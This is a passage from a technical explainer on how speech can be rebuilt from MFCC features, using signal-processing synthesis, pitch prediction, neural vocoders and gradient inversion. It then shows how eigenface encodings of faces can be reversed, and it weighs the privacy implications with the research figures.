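6. **Choose the phases.** Unvoiced waves get random phases, and voiced ones get phases built from a model.
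7. **Join the frames.** The server adds up the waves, scales them to match the transmitted energy, fades each frame in and out over 160 samples, and adds the frames together at intervals of 80.

#### Finding the magnitudes

The 23 band values are often too few to determine the strength of every harmonic. IBM's solution was to restrict the possible spectra. It assumes that the spectrum is a weighted sum of 23 fixed bumps, one for each mel filter, which leaves 23 unknown weights. The server samples every bump at the harmonic frequencies and works out what the phone's filter bank would produce from that bump alone. Chazan and colleagues then choose the weights γ that

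minimise Σₖ (bₖ − Σₗ γₗBₖₗ)², with every γₗ ≥ 0

where bₖ is the output of filter k according to the MFCCs, and Bₖₗ is what filter k would produce from bump l. In effect, they look for a smooth spectrum that would have given the phone the same features. ETSI's version solves the equations without the restriction on sign and then sets negative weights to zero.

In voiced frames, the server also uses its estimated spectrum to improve its guess about the ten dropped coefficients. It passes the spectrum through the filter bank, computes the coefficients from the output, and uses them in place of the averages. According to Ramabadran and colleagues, it does this twice.

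Motorola's simpler method treats the logarithms of the filter outputs as points on a curve and reads off the curve's height at each harmonic. The standard mixes the two estimates in proportions that depend on the pitch, giving IBM's a weight of about 34% for the highest voices and 91% for a voice near 82 Hz.

#### Inventing the phases

The phase of a voiced harmonic has three parts. The first continues the wave smoothly from the previous frame. The second comes from a stored pattern that the designers measured from a typical vocal-fold pulse. The third accounts for the effect of the vocal tract and comes from the estimated envelope. In experiments, Chazan and colleagues found that the second part was crucial but the third could be left out.

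None of these phases comes from the speaker's recording. The rebuilt speech has the speaker's approximate envelope, loudness and pitch contour, but a different waveform. Smoothing removes small irregularities in the voice, and the server removes the waves above about 3,700 Hz.

#### The listening tests

The standard's designers wanted reconstructed speech to be at least as intelligible as speech from LPC-10e, an older US military codec, and if possible to match its successor, MELP. Ramabadran and colleagues ran two tests. In one, the Diagnostic Rhyme Test, the listener hears a word once and chooses between two words that differ only in the first consonant. The listener can't use context to guess the word, so the test is sensitive to small losses of detail.

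The transcription test was closer to ordinary listening. The team prepared five passages from the *Wall Street Journal*, 5,827 words in all, each read by eight men and eight women. Two passages were clean, and the others had car, street or crowd noise added. Five professional transcribers each typed up all five passages, hearing each passage once and in a different version. The team counted words that were missing, wrong or only partly right.

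| Speech | Rhyme score, clean | Rhyme score, car noise | Average transcription error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.7 | 95.5 | 0.549% |
| Rebuilt from basic features | 93.0 | 88.8 | 0.995% |
| Rebuilt from noise-resistant features | 92.8 | 88.9 | 0.789% |
| MELP | 91.6 | 86.8 | 1.201% |
| LPC-10e | 86.9 | 81.3 | 5.526% |

The transcribers made 58 errors in 5,827 words of speech rebuilt from the basic features, compared with 32 for the original speech. In the two clean passages, they made 18 errors in 2,370 words, compared with 9 for the original. The error rate roughly doubled, but the transcribers still got more than 99% of the words right. The small difference between the two rebuilt versions may be due to chance, since only one transcriber heard each passage in each version. The rhyme test shows that some consonant detail was lost, especially in noise, but the transcribers could usually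 make up for it in connected prose.

This is strong evidence of a privacy risk. A server that receives the extended features can recover nearly everything the user said, at least when the user is reading English aloud.

### Predicting the pitch from the MFCCs

A phone that follows the basic standard doesn't send the pitch, so in 2005 Milner and colleagues predicted it from the spectral envelope, which correlates with pitch. The first formant, for example, tends to rise when the pitch rises. *Revisiting MFCCs* (Bezerra, Bastos and Montalvão, 2025) tested whether MFCCs are statistically independent of pitch, voicing and energy, and rejected independence for all three. These results show that a link exists but not how strong it is, and a weak link would be of little use to a server.

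#### The statistical model

The relation between pitch and envelope varies from one speech sound to another, so Milner and colleagues modelled each sound separately. They trained their model as follows:

1. Measure the pitch f of each training frame and attach it to the frame's MFCC vector x.
2. Train a hidden Markov model for each of 44 speech sounds and for silence. Each of these models describes a sound as a sequence of three stages, each with its own typical MFCCs.
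3. Assign every training frame to a stage, and separate the voiced frames from the unvoiced ones.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture model to the voiced frames in each stage. This describes them as a set of overlapping clusters and records how pitch and MFCCs vary together within each cluster.

To process new speech, the program first uses the hidden Markov models to decide which stage of which sound each frame belongs to. It then checks whether the frame fits the voiced or the unvoiced examples better, taking into account how often that stage is voiced. If the frame is voiced, each cluster predicts a pitch of

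f̂ = μ_f + Σ_fx Σ_xx⁻¹ (x − μ_x)

Here μ_f and μ_x are the cluster's average pitch and average MFCC vector. Σ_xx describes how the coefficients vary with one another, and Σ_fx describes how the pitch varies with each of them. The formula starts from the average pitch and adjusts it according to how far the frame's MFCCs are from the cluster's average. The program then averages the clusters' predictions, giving more weight to clusters that fit the frame well.

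The hidden Markov models identified only 65% of the speech sounds correctly, but the pitch predictions were still useful. Milner and colleagues concluded that finding a similar sound is usually good enough for predicting pitch.

#### How accurate the predictions are

They ran one test on a woman whose voice the model already knew, from 803 of her sentences. In another, they trained on 13 men and tested on ten different men. With eight clusters in each stage, the results were:

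| Measure | One known woman | Ten unseen men |
|---|---|---|
| Average pitch error | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| Voiced frames with a pitch error above 20% | 1.1% | 6.6% |
| Frames with the wrong voicing | 5.6% | 9.1% |

An error of 8.3% on a 125 Hz voice is about 10 Hz, or a little over a semitone. The true average is higher, because Milner and colleagues left out frames with errors above 20%. For the unseen men, including those frames would raise the average to at least 9%, even if each of their errors was only just above 20%. Leaving them out makes much less difference for the known woman.

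The test on unseen men is closer to an attack on a stranger, but because all the speakers were men, the model never had to handle the much wider range of pitch across both sexes. Milner and colleagues also don't compare the model with simply guessing the average male pitch every time, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the MFCCs and how much from men having similar pitch. The reference pitch for the men came from a program, which makes errors, while the woman's came from a laryngograph, a device that senses the movement of the vocal folds through the neck.

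#### What the speech sounds like

Milner and colleagues fed the predicted pitch and voicing into a sinusoidal synthesiser. They listened to many of the results and judged them good and intelligible. Some sounded monotone, particularly for men the model had not been trained on, because the model had missed large swings in pitch. These errors affected the intonation more than the words.

In 2009, Milner, Darch and Almajai reported a formal listening test in *Reconstructing Clean Speech from Noisy MFCC Vectors*. Each of 20 listeners rated 40 utterances on a five-point scale. In clean conditions, the original speech scored 4.9, and speech rebuilt by ETSI's method with the pitch measured from the original sound scored 4.1. Speech rebuilt from MFCCs alone scored 3.6, half a point lower. The speech again came from one woman whose voice the model had been trained on, so speech from someone outside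 the training data might well score lower.

Car noise at a tenth of the power of the speech raised the share of frames with wrongly predicted voicing from about 6% to 32%. Adjusting the model to expect that noise brought the share back down to 6%. At this noise level and a higher one, speech rebuilt with the adjusted model scored within about 0.2 points of speech rebuilt with the measured pitch. Background noise is therefore weak protection against an attacker who can estimate it.

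### Recognising the speaker

All of these tests measured how clear or pleasant the speech was. None of the teams asked listeners whether they recognised the speaker, or ran a speaker recognition program on the rebuilt sound. They aimed to recover the words, though the speaker's identity would also matter in a dispute over who had given an order.

A listener may give full marks to clear speech that sounds like somebody else, so high quality ratings don't show whether the original speaker is recognisable. With transmitted pitch, the rebuilt speech has two of the main cues to a person's identity, the formants and the pitch contour, so someone who knows the speaker well might recognise the voice. But the standard phase pattern and the strengthened formants would make different voices sound more alike. With predicted pitch, the pitch contour also moves towards those of the speakers in the training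 data, so recognition would probably be harder.

Researchers could answer the question by playing rebuilt speech to the speaker's friends or colleagues, mixed with rebuilt speech from other people of the same sex and similar age, and counting how often the listeners pick the right person. The result matters mainly when people might hear the reconstruction, because a program can identify speakers directly from the MFCCs.

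The evidence about words has a similar gap. The most realistic attack on the basic ETSI features would start from 13 coefficients per frame, with no transmitted pitch, and target a stranger of either sex. None of these studies counted how many words a listener would recover from such an attack. The transcription test relied on transmitted pitch, the tests of direct inversion used more information about the spectrum, and listeners judged speech with predicted pitch only informally or for its quality. A listener would probably still recover most of the words in English, but in Mandarin or Cantonese a wrong pitch contour could change some of them.

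## Rebuilding speech from MFCCs with neural networks

Signal-processing methods fill in the information missing from MFCCs using rules that an engineer chose, while a neural network learns from examples what that information usually is. The attacker trains the network on public recordings paired with their MFCCs, computed with the same settings as the victim's phone. The network generates audio from the MFCCs, and training adjusts the network to make that audio more like the original recording.

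The quality of the rebuilt speech depends heavily on how the program measures its likeness to the original. Suppose the program penalises the squared difference at each sample, and the MFCCs fit +1 and −1 equally well at some sample. An output of 0 then has the lowest expected penalty, though it is wrong in both cases. Across a whole waveform, this averaging removes fine, fast detail and makes the speech sound dull.

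Adversarial training adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real recordings from generated sound. Training penalises the first network, the generator, whenever the discriminator identifies its output as generated. A smoothed average is easy to recognise as generated, so the generator does better by producing a single realistic waveform. Together, the two networks form a generative adversarial network (GAN).

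### Separate models for pitch, pulse and noise

In *Speech waveform synthesis from MFCC sequences with generative adversarial networks* (2018), Juvela, Bollepalli and colleagues combined a GAN with older methods. They started from 20 MFCCs per frame, computed from 24 mel filters on speech sampled 16,000 times a second. Their system works through five steps:

1. **Predict the pitch.** A recurrent network, which carries information from frame to frame, chooses one of 255 pitch values or "unvoiced" for each frame.
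2. **Recover the envelope.** The program inverts the cosine transform and the mel filters with pseudo-inverses, as in direct inversion, and fits a smooth filter to the result.
3. **Generate a pulse.** A second network takes the MFCCs, pitch and voicing and produces the short pulse that excites the vocal tract. For training examples, Juvela and colleagues passed real speech through the inverse of the envelope filter, which leaves approximately the source.
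4. **Add noise.** The second network minimises squared error, so its pulses are too smooth. The GAN takes each smooth pulse together with white noise and adds realistic high-frequency roughness.
5. **Assemble the speech.** The program spaces the pulses according to the predicted pitch, uses plain white noise for unvoiced sounds, and passes everything through the envelope filter.

For a real pulse x and a generated pulse x′, the discriminator D minimises

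½E[(D(x) − 1)²] + ½E[D(x′)²]

where E is the average over training examples. This pushes its output towards 1 for real pulses and 0 for generated ones. The generator minimises

½E[(D(x′) − 1)²] + ½E[(D_L(x) − D_L(x′))²]

The first term shrinks as the discriminator's output for generated pulses approaches 1. D_L is the output of one of the discriminator's inner layers, so the second term rewards pulses that resemble real ones in the features the discriminator uses. Training alternates between the two networks.

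The pitch predictions were good, with a root-mean-square error of 9.4 Hz and the wrong voicing in 1.3% of frames for a woman's voice, and 4.2 Hz and 2.3% for a man's. Fifty listeners per test case compared rebuilt sentences with the originals and rated how annoying the degradation was. They preferred the GAN's pulses to the smooth ones, and the smooth ones to a plain train of clicks.

But Juvela and colleagues trained a separate system for each of two professional voice talents, using 1.8 hours of the man's speech and about four hours of the woman's. Few attackers have hours of clean speech from their victim, so the result shows what 20 MFCCs can yield in favourable conditions. The roughness also comes partly from random numbers, so it is deliberately invented, though this doesn't affect the words.

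### From coefficients straight to sound

*MFCCGAN* (Hasanabadi, Behdad and Gharavian, 2023) replaced these stages with a single generator, which stretches the MFCC sequence 256-fold in time to one value per sound sample. Three discriminators examine the output at different sampling rates. The network was trained on 13,000 utterances from LJSpeech, a collection of one woman reading aloud, and tested on 100 others. The table compares it with direct inversion by the Librosa library. STOI, the automatic intelligibility estimate, is out of 1 here, and NISQA is an automatic estimate of naturalness out of 5.

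| MFCCs per frame | STOI, Librosa | STOI, network | NISQA, Librosa | NISQA, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.62 | 2.90 |
| 24 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 2.40 | 2.91 |
| 36 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 2.65 | 3.08 |
| 39 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 2.69 | 3.21 |
| 80 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 3.08 | 3.58 |

The network helped most with 13 coefficients, where the most information is missing for direct inversion. With 36, it also did better than WORLD, a conventional vocoder that scored 0.69 on STOI using the true pitch and voicing in addition to the coefficients. Hasanabadi and colleagues then changed the discriminators' target for generated speech from 0 to that speech's STOI score. This raised the network's STOI only slightly but its NISQA score by 10%.

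These scores are now dated, and they probably understate how much 13 coefficients reveal. A similar network given 80 mel bands scored 0.94. Eighty MFCCs can describe a spectrum about as finely as 80 bands, so most of the gap between 0.78 and 0.94 must come from something other than missing information, perhaps the training or the scaling of the inputs.

A later vocoder could synthesize the voices of speakers it had not been trained on. In *Very Low Complexity Speech Synthesis Using Framewise Autoregressive GAN (FARGAN)*, Valin, Mustafa and Büthe (2024) generated speech from 20 numbers every 10 milliseconds: 18 cepstral coefficients on the Bark scale, which is closely related to the mel scale, plus the pitch period and a voicing value. FARGAN generates 40 samples at a time. In voiced speech, the wave nearly repeats every pitch period, so FARGAN uses its own output from exactly one period earlier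 as a starting point for the next samples.

Valin and colleagues trained FARGAN on 205 hours of speech from more than 900 speakers and tested it on English clips from two other databases. Listeners rated it equal to HiFi-GAN v1, a vocoder that needs about 60 times as much computation. It runs in real time on less than 1% of one processor core in a modern laptop or phone.

ETSI's extended features contain much the same information, with 13 coefficients, pitch and voicing every 10 milliseconds. An attacker who trained a similar vocoder on them could probably produce a more natural voice than the 2003 server did, although the phone's features only cover frequencies up to 4,000 Hz. With the basic features, the attacker would have to predict the pitch first. These tests, too, do not show how many of a stranger's words an attacker could recover from the basic features.

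### Mel vocoders in 2026

Current vocoders mostly start from mel spectrograms, and the best now nearly match recordings in quality. In *EffVOC*, Shi, Welker and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 93 speakers and tested it on eight others. Eight listeners rated each of 160 files from 1 to 5. At 48,000 samples a second, speech rebuilt from 80 mel bands averaged 4.11, compared with 4.15 for the real recordings. At 16,000 samples a second, the best version scored 4.15, compared with 4.20 for the recordings.

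Leaving out the phase therefore gives little protection. Even Griffin and Lim's old method scored 3.95 at the lower sampling rate when given the full magnitude spectrum and 100 iterations.

The 4.11 result does not indicate the quality an attacker can expect from MFCCs, because Shi and colleagues use much denser features. They compute 80 mel bands 200 times a second, or 16,000 numbers a second. This matches the number of samples per second in the version of the sound sampled at 16 kHz, and is about 12 times ETSI's 1,300 coefficients per second. Mel bands at this density also show individual harmonics in the lower part of the spectrum, which gives the vocoder much better evidence of the pitch.

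Many services do compute log-mel features, though, and these offer little privacy. Using the speech recogniser Whisper, Chae and Son recovered 94.3% of words from detailed log-mel features, compared with 94.5% from the original audio, so the features had lost almost nothing that the recogniser could use.

### When the attacker starts from gradients

*Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* seems to show that MFCCs are much safer than mel spectrograms. Li, Zhang and Liu attacked the gradients that a device sends while it helps to train a shared model. The attacker, who is either the server or someone who intercepts the transmission, never sees a feature vector and has to reconstruct it from the gradients.

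To do so, the attacker starts from guessed features u′, computes the gradient those features would produce, and repeatedly adjusts u′ to minimise

‖Δθ − ∇L(u′)‖² + λr(u′)

Δθ is the gradient the device sent, and ∇L(u′) is the gradient computed from the guess u′. The term r(u′) penalises jumps between neighbouring values, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. After adjusting the guess 8,000 times, Li, Zhang and Liu turned the recovered features into sound by direct inversion.

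The shared model was a small network that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "yes", "stop" and "left", in one-second recordings. One version took 32 mel bands as input, and the other took 32 MFCCs computed from 128 filters. Li, Zhang and Liu attacked 400 recordings with each version, and also inverted the true features for comparison. They then used a speaker verification program to test whether the speech rebuilt from gradients and the original came from the same person.

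| Starting point | PESQ | STOI | Accepted as the same speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mel spectrogram | 2.11 | 0.81 | not tested |
| True MFCCs | 2.10 | 0.79 | not tested |
| Gradients, mel model | 2.04 | 0.80 | 90.5% |
| Gradients, MFCC model | 1.39 | 0.43 | 2.5% |

Gradients from the mel version leaked far more of both the speech and the speaker's identity. But the first two rows are nearly equal, which means that anyone who already had the MFCCs could rebuild the speech about as well as from the mel spectrogram. The protection therefore came from the difficulty of recovering MFCCs from a gradient. Li, Zhang and Liu suggest that small errors in the coefficients, which are on a decibel scale, grow large when converted back to sound. A service that receives MFCCs directly doesn't need to recover them from a gradient.

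The comparison has other limits. It used 32 coefficients, more than twice as many as a phone following the ETSI standard sends. Each gradient came from a single recording, which favours the attacker because a gradient from many recordings would mix them. Nobody transcribed the rebuilt commands, so the evidence about whether their words can be understood is indirect. Direct inversion of 32 MFCCs scored 0.79 on STOI here, while Hasanabadi and colleagues got 0.54 from 36 MFCCs with the same library. The recordings and settings differed, so STOI scores from different papers are hard to compare.

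### Natural speech with the wrong words

A generator learns to produce realistic speech, but that goal doesn't require the speech to match what the victim said, so one could reasonably object that an impressive reconstruction may be largely made up.

Good evidence supports the objection, mostly from neighbouring problems. In *Are These Even Words?*, de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2025) had a network generate speech with no information about what to say. It produced fluent gibberish, which DistillMOS, an automatic quality measure, consistently scored well. They also asked ten people to transcribe 125 clips that various systems had generated from silent video of moving lips. The correlation between DistillMOS and the transcribers' word error rate was 0.01. On ordinary noisy speech, where nothing is invented, the correlation between DistillMOS and errors in the speech sounds was 0.77.

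Human raters can miss the problem too. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang et al., 2025) reports the results of a contest to clean up damaged recordings. Listeners gave the highest score, 3.69 out of 5, to a purely generative system that came last of 22 in preserving the speaker's voice. A speech recogniser got 73.4% of characters right from the damaged recordings, but only 67.9% from the system's output. For Chinese, the figure fell from 69.3% to 20.1%. Japanese was absent from the training data, and with very noisy Japanese input the output sometimes resembled English or another European language. The raters heard only English clips and had no originals to compare them with, so they had little chance of noticing a wrong word or a changed voice.

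Speech compression is an even clearer example, because the input isn't noisy. In *Ultra-Low-Bitrate Mel-Spectrogram-based Neural Speech Coding*, Du, Ai and colleagues (2026) compared systems that compress speech to 250 bits per second. Listeners rated BigCodec and FocalCodec similarly for naturalness, at 3.74 and 3.65, but their word error rates were 41% and 5%.

A test of naturalness, whether it uses listeners or an automatic measure such as UTMOS, shows only whether the rebuilt speech sounds like a person talking. To check the words, a researcher has to transcribe the rebuilt speech and count errors against what the speaker said. A recogniser may guess an unclear word from its context, but if the guess is right, the word has still leaked. To check the voice, the researcher can compare speaker embeddings of the rebuilt and original speech, as *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural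 Audio Codecs* (2026) does, or ask listeners to compare the two. STOI and NISQA scores for speech rebuilt from 13 MFCCs are therefore at best suggestive evidence of a leak.

A network that rebuilds speech from MFCCs will probably invent few words if the speech is clean and the features arrive frame by frame. The worst inventions in the contest came from very noisy input, where the words were already unclear. MFCCs of clean speech keep the envelope, which carries most of the words. FocalCodec can preserve 95% of words at 250 bits a second, while ETSI's basic features use 4,800. That is a wide margin, even though MFCCs use their bits less efficiently than a trained codec. The network is more likely to invent pitch and the finer qualities of a voice. Invention is also more likely when the speech is in a language missing from the training data.

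An attacker can check the rebuilt speech without the original recording by computing its MFCCs and comparing them with the stolen ones. If the network produced "fifty" where the speaker said "fifteen", the coefficients for those frames should differ. This check would catch many invented words, but it can't catch invented details that barely change the MFCCs, such as a different phase or a slightly different pitch.

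### Averaging a whole recording

Some classifiers don't need the sequence of frames, and the sender can replace it with a single average:

c̄ = (1/T) Σₜ cₜ

where cₜ is the MFCC vector of frame t and T is the number of frames. Ten seconds of speech then shrinks from 13,000 coefficients to 13. The sum is the same in any order, so the average can't show which sound came first. Even a recording played backwards has almost the same average as the original, since reversing a frame leaves its magnitudes unchanged.

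A generator given c̄ could still produce fluent speech, perhaps with roughly the right timbre, but the words would be made up. Chae and Son tested coarse features that were averaged over only one second at a time. Even this milder averaging hid nearly all the words from their decoder, but it did not hide the speaker. Averaging over a longer recording should hide the words even better, but there is no reason to expect it to hide the speaker.

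Very short recordings are an exception. If the recording holds a single command from a known list, the attacker doesn't need the order of the sounds to identify the command. The hiss at the end of "yes" would shift the average, so a classifier might well tell it from "no" without rebuilding any speech.

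## How eigenfaces encode a face and how the encoding is reversed

An attacker can rebuild a face from its eigenface coefficients with one matrix multiplication and one addition, whereas rebuilding speech from MFCCs takes a synthesiser or a neural network to supply the missing pitch, phase and fine detail. Eigenfaces are the simplest way to see why a reconstruction attack works, because the encoder and the decoder are one line of algebra each. They are now a historical method. According to Han, Li and Denzler's *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition in Hybrid Frequency-Color Domain*, the most sophisticated recognisers are deep neural networks trained on millions of face images.

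### From compressing pictures to recognising people

Eigenfaces began as a way to reconstruct faces, whereas engineers designed MFCCs for recognition and only later worked out how to recover the speech. In *Low-dimensional procedure for the characterization of human faces*, Sirovich and Kirby (1987) set out to describe a face in as few numbers as possible. They photographed 115 passing students and stored each face as 128 × 128 grey levels. About 40 numbers per face were enough to produce a good copy of the region around the eyes and nose. The numbers gave the proportions in which to mix a set of standard images, which they called eigenpictures.

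Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, turned this encoding into a face recogniser. They reasoned that if a few numbers are enough to rebuild a face, it should be possible to recognise a person by comparing those numbers with stored ones. This is a privacy concern because the feature vector was originally a way to compress photographs.

### The encoder

The program treats each image as a list x of grey levels, one per pixel. It learns the encoder from a training set of M faces and then applies it to new ones:

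1. **Align the images.** Every face must have its eyes in the same place and be the same size. Sirovich and Kirby did this by eye, with cross-hairs on a monitor: the vertical line ran down the middle of the face and the horizontal one through the pupils.
2. **Subtract the mean face.** The mean μ is the pixel-by-pixel average of the training images. What remains, x − μ, is the way this face differs from the average.
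3. **Find the eigenfaces.** The covariance matrix C = (1/M) Σₙ (xₙ − μ)(xₙ − μ)ᵀ records how every pair of pixels varies together across the training set. Its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … are the directions in which the faces vary, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along uᵢ. Principal component analysis keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, as the columns of a matrix U.
4. **Encode.** The feature vector is y = Uᵀ(x − μ), a list of k coefficients.
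5. **Compare.** The recogniser picks the known person whose stored vector lies closest to y. If even that one is too far away, it reports an unknown face.

Each eigenface has as many entries as the original image, so it can be displayed as a picture, which looks like a ghostly face. The eigenfaces all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so UᵀU is the identity matrix, a property the decoder depends on.

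For images of 128 × 128 pixels, the matrix C in step 3 has 16,384 × 16,384 entries, or about 268 million. Sirovich and Kirby thought no computer then envisaged could calculate its eigenvectors. But M training faces can vary in at most M − 1 independent directions, and every eigenface is a weighted sum of the training faces with the mean removed, so the program can find the weights from an M × M matrix instead. Turk and Pentland often trained on 16 photographs, so they needed only a 16 × 16 matrix.

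### The decoder

Reversing the encoder takes one line:

x̂ = μ + Uy

The attacker starts from the mean face and adds each eigenface multiplied by its coefficient.

No other mixture of the mean face and the eigenfaces comes closer to the original photograph. To see why, split the difference from the mean into two parts:

x − μ = Uy + r

Here r is whatever the eigenfaces can't represent. It is at right angles to all of them, because Uᵀr = Uᵀ(x − μ) − UᵀUy = y − y = 0. Now suppose the attacker tries some other list of weights w. By Pythagoras, the squared error is

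‖x − μ − Uw‖² = ‖U(y − w) + r‖² = ‖y − w‖² + ‖r‖²

The second term doesn't depend on w, and the first is zero only when w = y. So the stored coefficients y are the best possible weights, and the attacker doesn't need to search for weights or train a model.

The attacker needs μ and U to reverse the encoding. These make up the entire encoder, so a white-box attacker has them by definition. An attacker without them can train a neural network to do the decoding. *Investigating Privacy Leakage in Dimensionality Reduction Methods via Reconstruction Attack* (Lumbut and Ponnoprat, 2024) demonstrates this for images of digits and chest X-rays.

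The same algebra has an awkward consequence for anyone hoping to separate recognition from reconstruction. Multiplying by U leaves lengths unchanged, so for any two faces a and b

‖yₐ − y_b‖ = ‖x̂ₐ − x̂_b‖

Comparing two feature vectors therefore gives exactly the same answer as rebuilding both faces and comparing them pixel by pixel. The rebuilt faces contain every difference the recogniser uses to tell two people apart, though a human viewer may not notice it.

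### A face with four pixels

A four-pixel image is small enough to work through by hand. Take

- μ = (100, 100, 100, 100)
- u₁ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1)
- u₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1)
- x = (140, 120, 90, 70)

Subtracting the mean gives x − μ = (40, 20, −10, −30). The coefficients are

y₁ = ½(40 + 20 + 10 + 30) = 50

y₂ = ½(40 − 20 − 10 + 30) = 20

so the feature vector is y = (50, 20). To reverse it, multiply and add:

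x̂ = μ + 50u₁ + 20u₂ = (135, 115, 85, 65)

Every pixel comes back 5 too dark, so the squared error is 4 × 5² = 100.

Four pixels allow four perpendicular directions, and the encoder dropped two of them. One is u₃ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), which measures overall brightness, and the coefficient of x along it is ½(40 + 20 − 10 − 30) = 10. The other is u₄ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1), with a coefficient of 0. The error of 100 is therefore the square of the coefficient along u₃. Here the attacker recovers the pattern of light and dark exactly and loses only the overall brightness, which a viewer would hardly notice.

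The image (165, 85, 55, 95) also gives the feature vector y = (50, 20), although its fourth pixel is much brighter than in x and its second much darker. Turk and Pentland note that an unlimited number of images share any given vector and that many of them look nothing like a face. This ambiguity does little to protect privacy, because the decoder always returns the one image with that vector that is built only from the mean and the eigenfaces. For an ordinary aligned photograph, that image is usually close to the original.

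### The method that compresses best hides least

In the example, the squared error equals the sum of the squared dropped coefficients. This holds for every image, since the full set of eigenvectors describes any image exactly. Over the training set, the average squared coefficient along uᵢ is the variance in that direction, which is λᵢ. So the average squared error is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues:

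average ‖x − x̂‖² = λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …

The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the faces, which is the same whichever directions the encoder keeps. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues, so the sum of the discarded ones is as small as it can be. With any other k directions, the average error of the best linear reconstruction would be at least as large. Kirby and Sirovich (1990), in *Application of the Karhunen-Loève Procedure for the Characterization of Human Faces*, list this minimum error among the attractions of the method, which they call by the name in their title. It helps with compressing pictures, which was their goal, but it is a drawback for privacy because, among all linear encodings of a face as k numbers, eigenfaces on average hide the least.

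The decoder in effect sets every dropped coefficient to zero. Kirby and Sirovich note that the coefficients are uncorrelated, so no linear formula could use the kept ones to predict the dropped ones more accurately than zero does. (With MFCCs, a program can partly predict pitch from the envelope because the two are correlated.) The coefficients may still be related nonlinearly, so a neural network trained on many faces might guess some of the missing detail.

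The formula is exact only for the training set. The error is usually larger for new faces, and how much larger depends on how well the training set represents them.

### How good the rebuilt faces were

Both Brown University papers measure error as ‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖, the size of the mistake divided by the size of the image.

| Face | Region rebuilt | Eigenfaces | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the 1987 training set | Eyes and nose | 40 | About 3% |
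| Outsider in deliberately poor lighting | Eyes and nose | 40 | 7.8% |
| Two women, after training only on men | Eyes and nose | 40 | 2.4% and 3.9% |
| Ten outsiders, 1990 (average) | Eyes, nose and mouth | 50 | 3.68% |

Turk and Pentland's 1987 source gave the error in the first row as 3%, but Turk and Pentland later quoted it as about 2%. Whole faces with hair and background needed more eigenfaces for the same error, though Sirovich and Kirby thought fewer than 100 would be enough. The 1990 images had 91 × 51 pixels, so 50 coefficients replaced 4,641 grey levels. Kirby and Sirovich judged the result a reasonable likeness.

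An error of 3% makes the reconstruction look better than it is, because the error is measured against the whole image, including the mean face that everyone shares. In the four-pixel example, the error is 10 on an image of size 217, or 4.6%. An attacker who ignored the feature vector and returned the mean face would have an error of 25%. Measured against x − μ, the part specific to this face, the error after using both coefficients is 18%.

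The 1990 paper allows a similar correction for real faces. Its first 50 eigenfaces contain 95% of the variance, so the typical error is √(1 − 0.95), or about 22%, of the size of a face's difference from the mean. With ten eigenfaces, which contain 82% of the variance, the error is about 42%. A face rebuilt from 50 coefficients is thus a good likeness with much of its individual detail slightly wrong, while one rebuilt from ten is only a rough likeness.

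The reconstruction recovers the broad pattern of light and dark, including the shape of the brow and nose, the shading of the cheeks, and the expression if the training faces varied in expression. Small marks such as a mole or a scar contribute little variance across a training set, so they mostly disappear. Colour and anything outside the crop cannot be recovered because the cropped greyscale images never contained them.

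The authors judged the likenesses by eye. Neither paper reports asking people who knew the students to name them from the rebuilt pictures, which would have been an easy test on a university campus. Friends would probably have recognised many of the 50-coefficient faces, but the percentages alone can't confirm this.

### Where the method fails

#### Faces unlike the training set

The decoder can only mix the mean face with the eigenfaces, so a feature that no training face had can't appear in the output. Kirby and Sirovich used photos of white men without beards, with their glasses off and most of their hair cropped out. If their encoder processed a man in glasses, the rebuilt face would probably have smudges around the eyes, since the closest patterns in the eigenfaces are shadows and eyebrows.

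The 1987 test reconstructed the two women's faces surprisingly well. Sirovich and Kirby took this as a sign that the region around the eyes and nose differs little between the sexes, at least without make-up. Two faces are weak evidence for that, and neither paper tested people of other ethnic backgrounds.

A larger and more varied training set helps an attacker reconstruct the faces of people outside it more accurately. Kirby and Sirovich state a theorem, without proof, that the average error for these outsiders falls as the training set grows, while the error for people in the set rises until the two are equal. They also found that adding a mirror image of every training face, an easy way to extend the set, reduced the outsiders' average error from 3.86% to 3.68%.

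People in the training set are the most exposed. If the encoder keeps all M − 1 eigenfaces, every training photograph can be reconstructed exactly from its encoding. Turk and Pentland recommended computing the eigenfaces from photographs of the people the system was meant to recognise, so in their design the registered users' faces would be the easiest to reconstruct.

#### Alignment, head size and lighting

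Turk and Pentland tested recognition on more than 2,500 images of 16 people. They trained the system on one image of each person, all taken under the same conditions, and kept seven eigenfaces. The system named the right person in 96% of images when the lighting changed, 85% when the tilt of the head changed and 64% when its size changed.

These are recognition scores, and a face that is recognised poorly can still be reconstructed well. Changing the size of the head worsens both recognition and reconstruction, because an eigenface is a fixed pattern of pixels. If the head is too large, its eyes fall where the eigenfaces have cheeks, and no combination of eigenfaces can put the eyes in the right place. But a service can't rely on bad alignment to protect its users, because its own recogniser needs good alignment.

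If the training photographs vary in lighting, some of the leading eigenfaces represent shadows, and the decoder can use them to reproduce the shadows in a face. Kirby and Sirovich found that their third eigenface was lopsided and attributed this to uneven background lighting on the day of the photographs. A system that uses such eigenfaces may reproduce a side-lit face quite well and still confuse it with someone else's face lit from the same side.

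#### Covered faces

Turk and Pentland also showed that the decoder could fill in the hidden part of a partly covered face. No eigenface represents the covering, so a mixture of training faces tends to replace it. The filled-in part may be close to the truth for a person in the training set, but for a stranger it would be made up, though plausible, much like the pitch that a network generates for speech.

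### Features chosen to separate people

Eigenfaces keep whatever varies most, and that is often not what distinguishes one person from another. Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997), in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, argued that a recogniser should use the names attached to its training photographs. They defined two kinds of scatter:

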